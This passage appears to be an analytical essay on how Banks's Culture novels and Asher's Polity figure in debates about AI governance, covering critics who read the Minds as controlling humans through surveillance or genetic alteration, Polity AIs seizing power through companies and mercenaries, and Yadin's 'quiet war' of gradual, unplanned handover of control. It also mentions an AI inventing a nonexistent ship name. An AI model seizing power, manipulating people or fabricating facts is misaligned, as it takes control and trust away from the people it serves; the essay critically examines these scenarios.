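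They also blame the novels, which they say "normalise a post-political order in which superintelligent systems govern society". They use "post-political" to mean that people no longer struggle over who should have power, because machines use it well on everyone's behalf. Readers who get used to this picture may stop asking who gave the machines their power and how anyone could take it back.

Boucher and McAvan centre their argument on Special Circumstances. They compare it to the "state of exception" described by the German legal theorist Carl Schmitt, in which a ruler suspends the normal rules to deal with an emergency. Special Circumstances justifies its misdeeds by their results. Boucher and McAvan fear that people building AI will excuse lost jobs and authoritarian politics in the same way, as necessary for a future in which everyone has plenty.

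The danger is real, but their evidence that Banks contributes to it is weak. The remarks they quote from Hassabis, Musk and Amodei praise the Culture without mentioning Special Circumstances. They infer from the name of Musk's family office that he sees himself as a superior mind who manipulates everyone else, but a name is weak evidence for that. They make a stronger case that the novels give people ready-made language for justifying their plans, without determining the plans themselves.

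"Post-political" is also too strong for the Orbitals, where anyone can call a vote. The term fits the Culture's policing better. Sci Phi Journal's *Why the Culture Wins* (2017) points out that a society with slap-drones needs no criminal justice system, and so loses one of the main functions of a state. The essay calls slap-drones a plausible extension of the ankle bracelets that already monitor offenders. If so, politics could fade without anyone deciding to abolish it, as machines took over one public job after another.

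The blogger boristhebrave gave a harsher reading in *The Culture Novels as a Dystopia* (2025). People had told him that the world needs more fiction about good superintelligence, like the Culture novels. He read the novels against their apparent intention and disbelieved the Culture's claims about itself unless events in the books confirmed them.

He finds the Culture's citizens suspiciously alike. Even Gurgeh, who is supposed to be an oddity, shares nearly all of the Culture's values, and people like him are common on Earth today. Nobody uses the Culture's technology to raise an army of clones, though it would be easy. He concludes that the Minds control the population, possibly by propaganda but more probably by altering people's genes.

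He finds the Minds, by contrast, too varied. If great intelligence made an AI good, superintelligences outside the Culture would share its values, and they don't. Minds also occasionally go rogue, and other Minds destroy them. He infers that the Minds have not solved alignment and that they keep order through surveillance and superior force. He thinks the founding Minds' values are locked in, while humans live like pets in a "sugar bowl" they cannot see.

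The argument about the Minds is better than the one about the humans. He writes that the Culture's population is five orders of magnitude (about a hundred thousand times) larger than Earth's, but Banks's figure of thirty trillion is less than four thousand times Earth's population. That is still large enough to include some odd people, but the novels follow only a handful, mostly on missions outside the Culture. A commenter in the Hacker News thread compared judging the Culture by these characters to judging England by a James Bond film.

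Another commenter there replied that a drone would stop anyone who tried to raise and indoctrinate clones. This supports the essay, because it means someone does enforce a limit, though most people would welcome this one.

The first version of the essay also mentioned a ship called *Absconding with Style*. After a reader could find no trace of it, boristhebrave admitted that an AI had made it up while he was refreshing his memory of *Excession*, and he deleted the line. The essay also no longer includes a claim that about one per cent of Minds are Eccentrics, which a Hacker News commenter had challenged.

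Some readers accepted much of his description and still liked the Culture. One commenter on the LessWrong copy of the essay agreed that humans lose a lot of power but preferred it that way, because human decision-makers could not have won the Idiran war. He wrote that if his life depended on beating Garry Kasparov at chess, he would let the chess program Stockfish choose the moves. This reasoning works for chess, and perhaps for a war, because everyone on the same side wants to win. But much of politics is about deciding what to aim for, and skill at reaching goals doesn't qualify anyone to choose them.

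Another LessWrong reader was appalled that most citizens choose to die after a few centuries. He argued that a civilisation that can edit minds should treat boredom with life as seriously as cancer. He would still "absolutely" live there, and a Hacker News commenter said he would enter the "sugar cage" without hesitation. Their eagerness supports the remark in *Brass Man* that it is hard to start a revolution among comfortable people.

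### The Polity in the debate

One reader in the Hacker News thread guessed that if AI became generally intelligent, people would let it handle everything because that would be easiest. He had the Culture in mind, but his prediction is closer to Asher's Quiet War.

In his February 2026 blog essay *Quiet War*, Yadin argues that Asher's version of an AI takeover is much more realistic than the one in the *Terminator* films, where a machine decides within microseconds to exterminate humanity. He mentions the Culture only in passing and thinks the Polity may be more relatable. He claims that "our quiet war has already begun". Companies and governments are handing decisions about finance, hiring, logistics and public administration to automated systems, while individuals rely on AI assistants for convenience. European law tries to keep humans in charge of high-risk systems, but Yadin cites researchers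 who expect the human supervisors to approve whatever the AI recommends.

Yadin's scenario is less like Asher's than his quotation from *Brass Man* suggests, because the quotation leaves out the AIs' companies and mercenaries. Those AIs meant to take power, whereas in Yadin's account nobody plans the outcome, a dictatorship with no dictator to blame or overthrow. He says that present AI has no goals of its own and only carries out processes that people define. That was already too simple in early 2026, when AI agents could plan and carry out long tasks, though people still usually set the tasks. Yadin mainly takes from Asher the idea that people will give up control willingly if the machines make life easier, which doesn't depend on whether the machines want power.

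The other uses of the Polity are less substantial. In the Hacker News thread, a commenter answered the call for more fiction about good superintelligence by writing that Asher "did pretty well with his Polity universe". He mentioned its AIs' "capacity for playful violence" and then the crab-like aliens, but didn't say what makes the Polity a good future or mention Earth Central's crime. SelfAwarePatterns, a blog largely about consciousness and science, has described the Polity many times, by its author's count, but its description of AIs that rule "more or less benignly" introduces a book review, not an argument about real AI.
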